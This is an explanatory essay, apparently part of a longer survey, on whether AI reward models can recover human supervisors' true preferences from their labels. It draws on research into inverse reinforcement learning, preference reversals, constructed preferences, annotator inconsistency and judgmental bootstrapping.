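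Suppose a person counts a reward one step away at 90% of its value. A gain of 900 now followed by a loss of 1,000 at the next step is then worth nothing to her, so she behaves the same way whether or not her reward includes this package. A learner that estimates her discount at 91% would value the package at a loss of 10. The learner cannot determine from her behaviour whether to include the package, even though including it changes the total the learner calculates. Multiplying the gain and the loss by a thousand makes the difference between the two valuations a thousand times larger without changing anything she does.

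Knowing how she discounts is not enough either. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) studies people who discount hyperbolically, as the walker tempted by donuts did. In its example, buying a gym membership has a reward of −1, exercising has a reward of −16, and the benefit afterwards has a reward of 30. A reward t steps away counts for 1/(1 + t) of its value. At the start, the plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, so she prefers it to going home. Once she is a member, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so she would rather go home.

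What she does depends on how well she knows herself. A *resolute* person sticks to the plan and exercises. A *naive* one buys the membership and then goes home. A *sophisticated* one foresees that she wouldn't exercise, so she never buys it.

Suppose an observer knows that she is naive, knows her exact discount function, and sees her buy the membership and then go home. The rewards above explain this, but so does a different set in which owning the membership is worth 1, exercising costs 1 and the benefit is worth nothing. Under both sets, buying at first looks one point better to her than not buying, and later going home looks one point better than exercising, so even the frequency of her slips would be the same. Yet an adviser who counted later rewards in full, to free her from temptation, should send her to exercise under the first set and home under the second.

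Skalse and Abate prove that this kind of ambiguity is general. In almost any environment where each episode must end, unlimited observations of a hyperbolic discounter can leave the reward too uncertain to predict what she would do with a consistent discount rate. Observing her in other situations might help. For example, the two women would probably behave differently if they were offered the benefit without the exercise. But the observer has to arrange the right offer, because watching more gym visits would not provide the same information.

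Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) are more hopeful in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*. They also begin with a bad case, in which a person's behaviour is arbitrarily close to the learner's model but the inferred reward is still far from the truth. They construct it by altering the person's probabilities only at the exact actions that appear in the data, which is unlikely to occur in practice. They then prove that, under a smoothness condition, the expected squared error in the reward is at most a constant times the error in the model of the person. The condition roughly means that once an action has become less attractive as some reward rises, it does not become more attractive again as that reward rises further.

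Hong and colleagues tested this in simulated mazes and in Lunar Lander, a game about steering a spacecraft onto a landing pad. In one version, ten people played, and many crashed before they had moved far enough sideways because they misjudged gravity. The researchers trained a model to imitate these players and used it to stand in for them. The learner's estimate of where the players wanted to land steadily improved as its assumptions about how they played moved from near-perfect play towards this model.

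The hopeful result assumes that exactly one reward fits the data best, and Skalse and Abate object that this is false in most real cases. The assumption was reasonable in Lunar Lander, where players clearly wanted to land and the only unknown was a single number, the position of the pad. It is less reasonable for the labeller, because the dispute is over whether her reward includes length at all. The theorems about discounting concern sequences of actions, so they do not directly cover a single choice between two replies. But both groups' results suggest that a better model of her errors helps most when only a few possible rewards remain.

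### Learning how people err

People often agree when they judge each other's mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude from this that people must share assumptions that do not come from observed behaviour. They call these *normative assumptions* because they specify which rewards are plausible and what counts as reasonable conduct. They hope that a learner given a few of these assumptions could infer the rest from enough data. For the labeller, it might be enough to assume that padding adds no value to a reply. A developer could supply that assumption, or the student might draw it from what it learned about people during pretraining.

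In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tested how well they could infer what people want from weak assumptions about how they plan. They simulated twelve kinds of people moving through small grids, some short-sighted, some overconfident, some prone to temptation, with and without noise. A neural network learned how each kind of person planned, and they used it to infer what the person wanted. They assumed that a person plans the same way in similar environments. They also assumed either that the learner knew the true reward in some environments, or that the person was close to rational. In the second case, they first trained the network to plan perfectly and then let it adjust.

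The score was how much of the available reward a perfect planner would collect if it pursued the inferred goals:

| What the learner assumed | Average share of the maximum reward |
|---|---|
| The person is perfectly rational | 67.0% |
| The person is noisily rational | 79.7% |
| Rewards are known for 7,000 of 8,000 environments | 89.5% |
| The person is close to rational | 86.4% |
| Neither known rewards nor near-rationality | 2.6% |

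The last row is what we would expect from the theorem. Without a starting point, the network found a planner and a reward that together reproduced the behaviour, but the reward on its own meant almost nothing. This version still made the most accurate predictions. When the researchers moved the walls and had each method predict what a perfectly rational person would do next, it was right 72% of the time, compared with 64% for the version that started near rationality. A developer choosing between the two by predictive accuracy would therefore have picked the one that had learned nothing useful about what the person wanted.

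The assumption that people are roughly competent is therefore small but has a large effect. It also excludes the reversed and indifferent accounts of the labeller, since a competent person does not pursue the opposite of what she wants. It does not exclude the fully rational account, which treats her as more competent than the intended account does. Known rewards could exclude it, if the student saw pairs where everyone agreed on the better reply and the labeller still chose the long one. But someone would have to know her values on those pairs from something other than her choices, and her length bias would have to work the same way on the other pairs.

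The method also lost reward because its neural network planned poorly. When the person was perfectly rational, it recovered about 87% of the reward, while an exact planning algorithm recovered 98%. Shah and colleagues judged that this loss outweighed the benefit of learning the biases. Better planning networks than those available in 2019 could reduce the loss, but the method would still need a starting assumption.

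A person's irrationality can make their values easier to infer if the learner models it correctly. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, simulated drivers who had to merge between other cars. Those who planned far ahead merged in much the same way whether or not they cared about speed, so an observer learned almost nothing about which of four possible rewards they had. Short-sighted drivers went off the road to overtake if they cared enough about speed, so an observer who knew how short-sighted they were removed about half of the uncertainty about their reward.

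The same thing can happen with labels. A labeller who never makes mistakes marks the better reply every time, whether it is slightly better or vastly better. If she instead makes mistakes at the rate the Bradley–Terry formula predicts, she marks the better reply more often when its lead is larger, so how often she chooses it shows how strongly she prefers it. A systematic error can also be informative. If the student is given that length adds exactly three points, and she chooses the short candid reply 27% of the time, the student can infer that this reply trails by one point and that candour is therefore worth two.

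This depends on having the right model of how people choose. When Chan and colleagues treated systematically biased people as merely noisy, the inferences were sometimes worse than if the observer had ignored the behaviour and kept its initial guess. Knowing the kind of bias but not its strength was often enough to make much better inferences. This is encouraging for the length problem, where researchers already know the kind of bias to look for, but it helps less with a bias nobody has noticed. Every person in these experiments was simulated, so the results do not show how often a real labeller's errors fit a known type.

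### Welfare without hidden values

Economists faced the same problem after experiments showed that people's choices often depend on apparently irrelevant details. In *Beyond Revealed Preference* (2009), Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel tried to judge what is good for a person without reconstructing hidden values. They separate the options from the circumstances of the choice, such as the order the options appear in. They count one option as better than another if the person never chooses the second when both are available, whatever the circumstances.

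Suppose the labeller sees each pair twice, with the replies' positions swapped the second time. If she marks the candid reply both times, the rule ranks it higher. If she marks the reply on the left both times, the rule gives no ranking. This avoids attributing to her a preference that her choices don't show, but a student that has to send the patient one of the replies needs some other way to choose.

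It is harder to say whether length is part of the reply or a circumstance of the choice. If it is part of the reply, her choice of the long evasive reply over the short candid one still counts as her preference. If it is a circumstance, her labels conflict and the rule gives no answer. Bernheim and Rangel allow the observer to discard choices when there is evidence that the person misunderstood her options. If she had mistaken padding for medical detail, the student could drop the pairs with unequal lengths, and the remaining labels would favour candour. But evidence of that mistake has to come from outside her choices, such as from a test of what she had understood.

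In *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden criticise economists for assuming that such corrections would reveal a person's true preferences. This assumption pictures the person as a rational agent inside a faulty psychological shell, and they find no psychological basis for that inner agent. Suppose a man takes cake when it is at the front of a cafeteria counter and fruit when the fruit is at the front. Better information and more careful reasoning need not settle which he really prefers, because seeing the cake first may make him want it more without any error of reasoning.

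This objection is weaker when the person herself rejects the influence, as the labeller would if someone showed her that length had decided her choice. Correcting for length then applies her own standard. The objection is stronger for how she balances candour and comfort. If she balances them differently when a patient's message sounds frightened than when it states the same facts calmly, she may not regard either choice as a mistake.

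## Whether the supervisor has a stable preference to recover

The labeller who leans towards candour when a patient sounds calm, and towards comfort when the same patient sounds frightened, may have a subtle preference that accounts for fear. Or she may have no settled view and work out an answer each time from whatever the message brings to mind. Her answer would then express a *constructed preference*, which a person forms while answering, influenced by wording and context, rather than recalls from memory. In that case there may be no single ranking for the student to recover.

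Slovic, in *The Construction of Preference*, uses a joke about three baseball umpires to illustrate how preferences might relate to what people report. The first umpire calls pitches as he sees them, the second calls them as they are, and the third says, "They ain't nothing till I call them." Slovic thinks preferences are often like the third umpire's pitches, in that people form them only when asked, especially when the options are complex and unfamiliar, such as careers or surgical treatments.

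### Choosing a bet and pricing it

The classic evidence comes from *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions* (Lichtenstein and Slovic, 1971), in which 173 students chose between pairs of bets with imaginary money. In one pair, the safe bet offered a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1. The long shot offered a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. Both are worth about $3.95 on average.

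About an hour later, the students saw each bet on its own and named the lowest price at which they would sell it. Someone who prefers the safe bet should ask more for it. But 127 students (73%) asked more for the long shot every time they had chosen the safe bet from a pair.

Random lapses don't explain this. If each student had one ranking and sometimes slipped, the best-fitting model would predict equally many reversals in each direction. But in 42.5% of the responses, students chose the safe bet and put a higher price on the long shot, while only 3.1% showed the opposite reversal. The students were not indifferent either, because they reported equally strong preferences whether or not they later reversed them.

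Lichtenstein and Slovic's explanation is that the two tasks lead people to think differently. To name a price for a bet, people start from the amount they could win and lower it to allow for the odds, but not by enough. People choosing between two bets have no such starting point, so they give the odds more weight.

In one interview that Lichtenstein and Slovic transcribed, a student had chosen the safe bet over the long shot three times out of three. He had priced the safe bet at 400 points each time, and the long shot at 500, 650 and 550. The interviewer showed him that he would therefore pay 550 points for the long shot, swap it for the safe bet, and sell that for 401, losing 149 points without playing either bet. He admitted that his answers were inconsistent, but said he would still be happier playing the safe bet and that lowering his price for the long shot felt wrong. Repeating the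 same question would not have exposed the inconsistency, because his answers to each kind of question were steady.

Slovic recounts that the economists David Grether and Charles Plott set out to discredit evidence of such reversals and found that the reversals persisted despite their controls. Others eventually eliminated them in markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. People in those markets may have discovered what they had wanted all along, or they may have learned to be consistent because of the penalties.

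Preference data for RLHF mostly come from choices between pairs, and this format may itself affect the preferences people express. Slovic describes a choice between two road safety programmes in which 67% of people chose the one that saved more lives at a higher cost per life. Other people filled in a missing number to make the two programmes equally attractive, and only 4% of their answers implied the same preference. People seem to give the most important quality more weight when they choose than when they work out a trade-off. If the labeller considers candour more important than comfort, she may therefore favour candour more when choosing between two responses than when judging how much comfort would make up for an evasion.

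People may also answer when they have no preference at all. In 1964, the political scientist Philip Converse found that when people answered the same political questions again much later, their old and new answers were only weakly correlated for some questions. Many people seemed to have picked an answer without having an opinion, perhaps to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. Such an answer expresses a *non-attitude*. We learn nothing about what a person values from a non-attitude, whereas a constructed preference at least reflects considerations that matter to her, such as winning money or avoiding a loss.

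### Defending a choice they did not make

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested whether people notice when a response they rejected is presented as their choice. Each of 50 online participants compared 20 pairs of AI responses. After half of the comparisons, they saw a response labeled as their choice and explained why it was better. Four times per person, this was the response they had rejected. Participants pointed out only 18 of these 200 swaps (9%), and 39 of the 50 participants pointed out none.

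Their explanations for the other 182 swaps were of three kinds:

- In 71 cases (35.5% of all swaps), the explanation was too vague to trace to either response, such as "Good response. I like it".
- In 42 cases (21%), people praised something in the response they had rejected. One had chosen an explanation of how Lucifer came to be associated with the planet Venus. Shown a response that called Lucifer a planet, this person praised it as specific and accurate.
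- In 69 cases (34.5%), people praised something that appeared only in the response they had originally chosen. One liked the further details about what Columbus wanted to do, which were not in the response on the screen.

People who praised the missing response must have been relying on memory. Something about it had impressed them enough to come to mind as a reason, even though they let the other response stand as their choice. This hints at a preference they did not defend, but they could have remembered a detail that played no part in their original choice. Some may also have noticed the swap and kept quiet, since nine participants who had not objected to any swap described the trick in a questionnaire afterwards.

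The swap came after the choice, when an ordinary labelling system would already have recorded what the person preferred, so the experiment does not show that 91% of preference labels are wrong. Wu, who also trained reward models on deliberately corrupted labels, notes that ordinary labelling does not require written reasons and often keeps both responses in view. More direct evidence about the labels is that participants agreed with the dataset's existing ones on only 56.1% of pairs, where guessing would give 50%. Many of these pairs may have given little reason to prefer either response, which would also make a swap easier to miss.

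### Four kinds of answer

Ghafouri and colleagues propose ways to tell what lies behind an answer. They examined 44 cases in PRISM, a dataset of people's ratings of chatbot replies, in which someone had rated the same reply to the same message at least 15 points differently on a 100-point scale. They sorted the cases into four types:

| Type of answer | Cases | Example of a chatbot's reply | Scores from one person |
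|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 | Answers "Hello" with a greeting and an offer of help | 10, 50, 100 |
| Constructed preference | 14 | Declines to judge whether Kanye West is a good role model | 87, 54 |
| Measurement artifact, such as a misread reply | 4 | Repeats the user's question word for word | 47, 1 |
| Genuine preference that is not yet settled | 1 | Agrees that anyone who leads an insurrection is not a good person | 63, 85 |

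They suggest several tests for new data. If a supervisor's answer changes when the same item returns later, it may be a non-attitude. If it changes with the wording, she may be constructing a preference. If it changes when the two options are swapped, she may be answering carelessly. Her answers to different questions about the same value should also be consistent. Answers that reflect a genuine preference should generally pass all of these tests, but so would the answers of someone who always takes "helpful" to mean "comforting" when the developer meant "informative".

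The four types are hard to tell apart. The average gap between scores was 36.5 points for non-attitudes and 33.1 for constructed preferences, so the ratings alone hardly separate those two. The researchers relied mainly on whether they could imagine a reasonable person having a preference about the content. This criterion is plausible for a greeting, but it reflects their judgment about the content and does not measure what the annotator thought. They also examined only cases in which the scores differed, so the counts do not show how common non-attitudes are among all ratings.

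They also measured inconsistency more broadly, by comparing the scores that the same person gave to very similar prompts. The scores differed by at least 15 points in 136 of 683 pairs (20%) in PRISM and in 240 of 673 (36%) in PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful a prompt is. Many of these differences may be reasonable, since only 65 of the 136 PRISM pairs involved the same reply, and people can rate different replies to one prompt differently. The PRISM rate also depends heavily on which pairs are included. It was 55% in a check of 43,933 pairs.

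The PluriHarms figure comes from seven pairs of prompts, and in four of them one prompt was more harmful than the other. The other three pairs, which the researchers considered equivalent, are a fairer test. In those pairs, a person's two scores were within 15 points of each other 71% of the time and more than 30 points apart 17% of the time. In the most extreme case, one person gave 100 to a request for help in dangerously overriding a nuclear reactor's controls and 0 to another version of the same request.

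### What filtering shows

If inconsistent annotators often have no real preference, removing them might help. Ghafouri and colleagues report that doing so in PluriHarms changes the majority verdict on whether a prompt is harmful for 18.6% of prompts. They simulated small labelling projects by repeatedly drawing five annotators and taking the majority verdict. The verdict changed on 17 prompts when they drew only from the more consistent half of annotators instead of from everyone, and on 11 when they drew only from the less consistent half.

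This shows that the choice of annotators affects the labels a student would learn from. The more consistent half rated prompts 13.2 points more harmful on average, so removing the other half would make the labels stricter as well as less noisy.

The people the filter removed may still have had preferences. The filter measures how much a person's ratings vary among different prompts on one theme, such as privacy, relative to random sets of prompts that the same person rated. It never compares two answers to the same question. Suppose one annotator judges every prompt by its severity, and gives a mild question about privacy 10 and a request for help with stalking 90. If her ratings vary as much within a theme as across themes, the filter would classify her as inconsistent. Another annotator who gives every privacy prompt 60 and every self-harm prompt 90 would pass.

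The changed verdicts also don't show that the filtered labels are closer to what people intend. Removing half of the annotators at random would change some verdicts too, so the useful comparison is between how many verdicts change under filtering and how many change under random removal. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering improves a reward model. If the more lenient annotators meant what they said, filtering them out would replace their values with other people's.

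### The same moral choice over two weeks

Repeating exactly the same question gives cleaner evidence. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) had people decide which of two invented patients should receive the only available kidney. Their larger study analysed answers from 52 people who saw the same six pairs up to 20 times over two weeks, with the layout shuffled and other pairs in between. For each pair, they measured stability as the share of a person's answers that matched that person's more frequent choice.

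Average stability was at least 99% on three pairs where nearly everyone agreed and 86% to 88% on three pairs that divided people. Someone who chose by coin toss 20 times would average about 59%, so the answers to the divisive pairs were far from random overall, though individual scores ranged from 50% to 100%.

People changed their answers more often when their other choices suggested they gave the two patients similar priority. They also took longer when they departed from their usual choice (13.7 seconds instead of 9.1 on one pair), so haste probably doesn't explain the changes. They may have been torn or, as Boerstler and colleagues point out, indifferent. If they were indifferent, they could choose different patients on different days while holding a stable view that both have about equal claims.

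The researchers also fitted a model to each person's answers from each session and compared the models' predictions for all possible pairs of patients. Models of the same person in different sessions agreed on 80% of pairs, compared with 73% for models of different people. People therefore seem to vary between sessions almost as much as they differ from each other, but part of the disagreement comes from the method, because models fitted to an artificial decision-maker who always followed the same rule agreed on only 89% of pairs.

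*Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025), a larger follow-up by many of the same researchers, studied 404 people over three to five sessions. On average, they changed their answers to repeated pairs 6% to 20% of the time, and more often when more considerations conflicted. Models of the same person from different sessions also agreed less when the sessions were further apart. This suggests that some people were gradually changing how they decided, since random lapses alone would not reduce agreement over time.

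Some participants came to rely on fewer of the eight facts about each patient. They may have worked out which facts mattered to them, or they may have grown tired of weighing all eight, and their choices alone don't show which happened. The student should learn from their later answers if they worked out what mattered, but from their earlier answers if they grew tired.

### Why an unsteady answer can still express a preference

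People answer consistently when one option is clearly better, as they did with the easy kidney pairs, so this evidence doesn't show that they generally lack preferences. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that many RLHF comparisons probably also have a clearly better option. But easy pairs reveal little about when comfort should take priority over candour. To learn that, a student needs labels on pairs the labeller finds difficult, and those labels are the most likely to change.

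A changing answer can also express a weak preference. If the labeller chooses the candid reply 75% of the time, the Bradley–Terry formula puts it 1.1 points ahead, and a student can learn that lead. Ghafouri and colleagues agree that training on such a preference can be defensible, as long as the variation doesn't come from something irrelevant. Suppose the labeller always chooses the candid reply when it is on the left, but only half the time when it is on the right. She still chooses it 75% of the time overall, but part of its lead comes from its position. Showing each pair in both orders would reveal the effect of position.

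Failing to notice a swap is weak evidence that no preference existed. A person can prefer one reply, forget which one she marked, and accept the website's record of her choice. A better test would be to show her the original pair again without telling her what she chose. Wu cites earlier experiments in which false reports of people's choices influenced their later choices, so the swap itself might change the preference the experimenter is trying to measure.

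The betting reversals are harder to dismiss, because the students gave steady and confident answers that conflicted. But when Lichtenstein and Slovic interviewed 11 students who had reversed their preferences while playing for real money, six changed an answer after a little persuasion, and three more did so after seeing how their conflicting answers could lose them money. The other two insisted that their original answers reflected their true feelings. A supervisor who revises one of her answers gives the stronger model a ranking to aim for, although pressure from the interviewer may have helped produce that ranking.

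### What recovery means for each kind of answer

If the labeller misread a reply, her label is a measurement artifact and does not show what she wants. She may still have a clear preference, which researchers can recover by asking her again with better instructions or a clearer layout.

When the supervisor has a genuine preference, recovering it still means agreeing with her intended ranking. If the preference is weak, the student should also recover its strength. It should not give a reply she favours three times out of four the same lead over the alternative as one she would choose every time.

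When a supervisor's label reflects a non-attitude, there is no preference to recover. If she has no preference between two friendly greetings, her label is arbitrary, and so is any large difference a student learns from it. The student should score the greetings about equally or train without the pair. If the developer needs one greeting to rank higher, the reason has to come from someone else.

If the supervisor's preference is constructed, the student has more than one possible target. It could learn how her answer depends on the question, for example that she favours comfort when a message sounds frightened. That would predict her labels, but it would not settle whether fear should make a difference. Or it could aim for the ranking she would reach after considering her conflicting answers together. Slovic cites a proposal that people who conduct surveys of this kind should work like architects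 who help to build a value, not like archaeologists who uncover one.

Suppose she compares the answers she gave the calm patient and the frightened one, and decides that fear is a good reason to hold back the survival rates. Then the patient's tone is part of her intended preference, and the student should learn its effect. If she decides that both patients deserve the same candour, the student should ignore the tone. But if her conclusion depends on which message she happens to reread first, her values do not determine a single answer, and a student that confidently picks one has not recovered it from her.

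## What judgments contain that the judge cannot state

Suppose the labeller does have a settled view of when comfort should take priority over candour. People often misdescribe how they make judgments, and their judgments can contain information that is missing from any rule they write down. Asking her for the rule would be the easiest way to teach her view to a student, but a student that learns from her labels could also pick up what the rule leaves out, along with errors she cannot describe either.

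### Explaining one's own judgments

*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) reviewed evidence that people may have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their judgments. Sometimes people don't realise that something affected their answer, and sometimes they don't know it was there at all. Nisbett and Wilson proposed that when people explain a judgment, they rely on theories about what would plausibly cause it. For example, if the labeller prefers a long, evasive reply, she may explain that it took the patient's fears seriously, because that is a sensible reason to prefer a reply. This could be true, but she might give the same explanation if she had preferred the reply because of its length.

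Recognising a rule may be easier than producing one. In this research, a person's *policy* is the set of weights she gives to the facts in front of her. Reilly and Doherty (1992), in *The assessment of self-insight in judgment policies*, found that people who could not describe their policy could still recognise it. A supervisor who cannot write a rule might therefore be able to choose the right one from several candidates.

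*Measuring Doctors' Self-insight into their Treatment Decisions* tested whether 32 British family doctors could pick out their own prescribing policies from sets that included other doctors' policies. The doctors recognised the policies they had described themselves no better than those the researchers had derived statistically from their decisions. This comparison doesn't show which of the two was closer to how the doctors actually prescribed.

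In *Self-insight research as (double) model recovery*, Rakow (2014) points out that these studies compare two reconstructions, one that a statistician infers from a person's judgments and one that the person describes. If they differ, the person may lack insight, or the statistician may have left out a fact that influenced the judgments. For example, if nobody recorded whether each patient sounded frightened, the labeller could correctly report that a patient's fear affects her judgments and still appear to be wrong.

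Even a good written rule leaves room for judgment. Spangher and colleagues cite research on food-safety inspectors who disagreed 60% of the time when applying the same written code to identical conditions. Reviewing each other's work reduced the disagreement, but adding rules did not.

### A model that outperforms its judge

A statistician can extract a policy from someone's judgments without asking for an explanation. Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, tested whether the extracted policy was more accurate than the person it came from. He used data in which 29 clinical psychologists rated how likely each of 861 psychiatric patients was to be psychotic. The patients had all been diagnosed with either psychosis or neurosis, and the psychologists saw only each patient's 11 scores from a personality questionnaire, the MMPI.

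Goldberg fitted a linear regression to each psychologist's ratings, choosing weights for the questionnaire scores so that the weighted sum came as close as possible to the ratings. He fitted these models without using the diagnoses, then compared both the ratings and the models' predictions with the diagnoses.

The typical psychologist's ratings correlated 0.28 with the diagnoses, and the typical model's correlated 0.31. For 25 of the 29 psychologists (86%), the model was more accurate than the psychologist. When Goldberg built the models from only a tenth of the patients and tested them on the rest, the models were still more accurate in 72% of the comparisons.

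These gains are small, and even the best possible weights for the 11 scores gave a correlation of only 0.46. But clinicians at the time believed that the diagnosis depended on complicated combinations of scores. A weighted sum cannot represent such combinations, so one might have expected it to do worse than the psychologists.

Goldberg's explanation was that people are inconsistent. They get bored, tired or distracted, so they judge the same case differently on different days, while a formula always applies the same weights. He compared this advantage with what a formula loses by being simple, using an equation from research on the psychologist Egon Brunswik's *lens model*. In this model, a person judges something she cannot observe directly, such as a diagnosis, through a set of observable cues, such as test scores. The equation for her accuracy is

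r = G × Rₑ × Rₛ + C × √(1 − Rₑ²) × √(1 − Rₛ²)

where

- r is the correlation between her judgments and the truth.
- Rₑ is the predictability of the truth, meaning how well the best weighted sum of the cues predicts it.
- Rₛ is her consistency, meaning how well a weighted sum of the cues predicts her judgments.
- G is the correlation between those two weighted sums, which shows how well her policy matches the best one.
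- C is the correlation between what the two sums leave unexplained. It is positive if she makes good use of information that her linear model misses.

The model of the judge is perfectly consistent and uses only the weighted sum, so its accuracy is G × Rₑ. Suppose G is 0.85, the predictability of the truth (Rₑ) is 0.7, the judge's consistency is 0.8, and C is 0. The judge's accuracy is then 0.85 × 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.476, and the model's is 0.85 × 0.7 = 0.595. With the other numbers unchanged, C would have to be about 0.28 for the judge to match the model's accuracy.

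Camerer's *General Conditions for the Success of Bootstrapping Models* (1981) combined this kind of analysis with results from many studies and concluded that replacing judges with models of their judgments (*bootstrapping*) improves accuracy slightly under almost any realistic conditions. Armstrong's *Judgmental Bootstrapping* (2001) reports that three studies found it also improved companies' production decisions.

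*Determinants of linear judgment* (Karelaia and Hogarth, 2007) pooled results from 259 judgment tasks in 78 papers. On average, people's judgments correlated 0.55 with the truth, and linear models of those people would have reached 0.64. The models' advantage was larger when people were less consistent and had less expertise. These averages may overstate the models' accuracy, which Karelaia and Hogarth calculated from the lens model equation without testing the models on new cases. They also assumed that C, the correlation between the parts of the judgments and the truth that linear models leave unexplained, was zero when an experimental paper did not report it.

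In *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models*, Kaufmann and Wittmann (2016) restricted their analysis to 52 tasks that resembled real decisions and gave people no feedback. The linear model was more accurate than the person in 42 of them, with an average gain of 0.07.

### What a simple model removes and what it keeps

Fitting one set of weights to hundreds of a judge's decisions averages out her random lapses but preserves her biases. In the lens equation, lapses lower Rₛ and bias lowers G. Replacing the judge with the fitted model raises Rₛ to 1 and leaves G unchanged. Goldberg quotes an earlier warning that if judges share a misconception about some piece of information, a model of them will also give it the wrong weight.

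A model can therefore be less accurate than the labeller on pairs affected by her bias. Suppose again that candour is worth two points to her and that length mistakenly adds three. She then chooses the candid reply 88% of the time when the replies are equally long, but only 27% of the time when the evasive one is longer. A model with the same scores and no lapses would always choose the candid reply when the lengths are equal and never when the evasive reply is longer. It would be right more often than she is overall only if the evasive reply were longer in fewer than about 31% of the pairs.

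Averaging different people's judgments can also remove lapses, and it keeps more of their skill than a linear model does. When Goldberg averaged all 29 psychologists' ratings of each patient, the correlation with the diagnoses rose to 0.35. A linear model of these averages reached 0.33. The averages had a consistency of 0.89, compared with 0.77 for the typical psychologist, so a model had less inconsistency to remove. C was also higher, at 0.13 instead of 0.08, so the model left out more of the skill that a weighted sum could not express.

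C reflects expertise that is hard to describe simply. In the tasks that Karelaia and Hogarth reviewed, C averaged 0.03 when experimenters gave people the cues and 0.13 when people had to find or assess the cues themselves. They suggest that people in the second group used information the researchers had not included in their models. C was also higher for experts (0.17) than for novices (0.03).

The results Kaufmann and Wittmann collected fit this pattern. Replacing novices with models improved accuracy by 0.12 on average, and replacing experts improved it by 0.03. In one of the studies, three pathologists examined 193 biopsy slides and judged how severe each patient's Hodgkin's disease was. A model based on nine cues predicted the patients' survival slightly less well than the pathologists did.

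The labeller's skill is probably of this kind. A regression on only the candour and comfort of each reply would have to trade them off at a fixed rate. It would miss the labeller's judgment that the rate should change when a patient asks only how to tell her children, and would treat those labels as noise.

A model's success is also only weak evidence that it has found the judge's own weights. *The robust beauty of improper linear models in decision making* (1979) discusses formulas that give every cue the same weight, and Karelaia and Hogarth note that equal weighting is generally a good default. If formulas with different weights can make similar predictions, a model may do well without weighing candour and comfort as the judge would.

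The evidence is thinnest for judgments about values, where there may be no separate truth to predict. Kaufmann and Wittmann found only four tasks with a subjective standard, such as another doctor's opinion. The average gain on these tasks was 0.03, with a margin of error that runs from a substantial loss to a substantial gain. Camerer recommended bootstrapping particularly when the standard of accuracy is missing or vague. That advice is reasonable if the judge's main problem is inconsistency, but without a standard nobody can measure G to find out whether the judge's policy is biased.

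### Measuring what words leave out

A large language model can read a whole text and learn complicated patterns, so it is not limited to a weighted sum of a few scores. Spangher and colleagues used such models to measure how fully written criteria can capture people's preferences. Their dataset, CreativePreferences, contains 317 million judgments of 2.8 million texts in mathematics, software, law, academia, journalism, fiction and humour. The judgments are decisions people had already made, such as accepting a paper, giving a story an award or upvoting a joke, rather than comparisons they were paid to make.

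The researchers turned these decisions into 42 prediction tasks and trained three kinds of model for each:

1. The *verifiable* model uses only checks that a program can carry out, such as how many failing software tests a change fixes.
2. The *articulated* model adds criteria written in words, such as whether every step in a proof follows from the last. A language model reads each text and scores it on these criteria.
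3. The *full* model learns directly from the texts and people's decisions, and also receives the scores on the criteria.

Each model has access to more information than the one before it. The *articulability gap* is how much better the full model predicts people's decisions than the articulated model does. The *verifiability gap* is the corresponding difference between the articulated and verifiable models.

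Accuracy is the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen successful text above a randomly chosen unsuccessful one, so guessing scores 0.5. On upvotes for stories in the Reddit community r/WritingPrompts, the articulated model scored 0.665 and the full model 0.792. Their leads over guessing were 0.165 and 0.292, so the criteria captured about 57% of the full model's lead.

This gap would be misleading if the researchers had missed good criteria. They gathered criteria from rubrics, professional guidance and community rules, and used four automatic methods to find more. To estimate what they had still missed, they borrowed a technique that ecologists use to estimate how many species nobody has seen yet. If the last round of searching improved accuracy by g, and a fraction μ of the criteria it proposed were new, the estimated value of the criteria still missing is at most

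g × μ / (1 − μ)

For example, if the last round improved accuracy by 0.004 and a fifth of its proposals were new, further searching should add no more than 0.001. This assumes that the search finds criteria in roughly descending order of value, so a single criterion far better than any found so far could make the estimate too low. The researchers tested the estimate by stopping seven earlier searches at 30 points, and the later gains stayed within the limit every time. For the Reddit stories, increasing the number of criteria from 8 to 144 raised the articulated model's score from 0.607 to 0.665, below the projected limit of 0.668.

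The gap would also be misleading if the full model relied on spurious cues, which predict people's decisions without reflecting the quality of the text. Spangher and colleagues looked for cues from outside the text, such as the time of day when someone posted it. They also looked for features that predicted decisions only because something else influenced both. For example, horror prompts might attract both first-person stories and more upvotes, which would make first-person narration look better than it is. Finally, they asked a language model which features had nothing to do with quality.

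The researchers removed the influence of the spurious cues by deleting them from the text, comparing only texts that shared them, or subtracting their estimated effect from the models' scores. On the Reddit stories, this lowered the full model's score from 0.79 towards a projected limit of 0.73. The researchers estimate that written criteria miss 34% to 43% of the shared preference in this task, though the two projected limits, 0.668 and 0.73, imply a smaller figure of about 27%. Spurious cues therefore seem to account for a substantial part of the original gap.

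Optimising the instructions for every criterion improved accuracy by at most 0.05, which did not close the gap. Using an ideal language model to apply the criteria would have changed accuracy by at most 0.031, and more complicated ways of combining the scores did not help. When the researchers tried to reconstruct the full model's rankings from the criteria, a large part of the rankings remained unexplained. On the Reddit stories, that part accounted for 85% of the gap.

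### Which judgments are hardest to put into words

The widest gaps were in creative writing and academic peer review, where the criteria missed 34% to 39% of the shared preference. Gaps also appeared in fields where computers can check much of the work, reaching 26% on some mathematics tasks and 28% on some software tasks. On a mathematics website, checks of correctness barely predicted which answers people accepted, and criteria such as a brief, clear argument predicted this better.

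Humour was easier to put into words than the researchers expected. Written criteria captured about 85% of what the full model could predict about Reddit upvotes for jokes, while programs captured much less. One of the best criteria was misdirection followed by a reveal. A preference can therefore be easy to describe to a capable reader even if nobody can write a program to check it.

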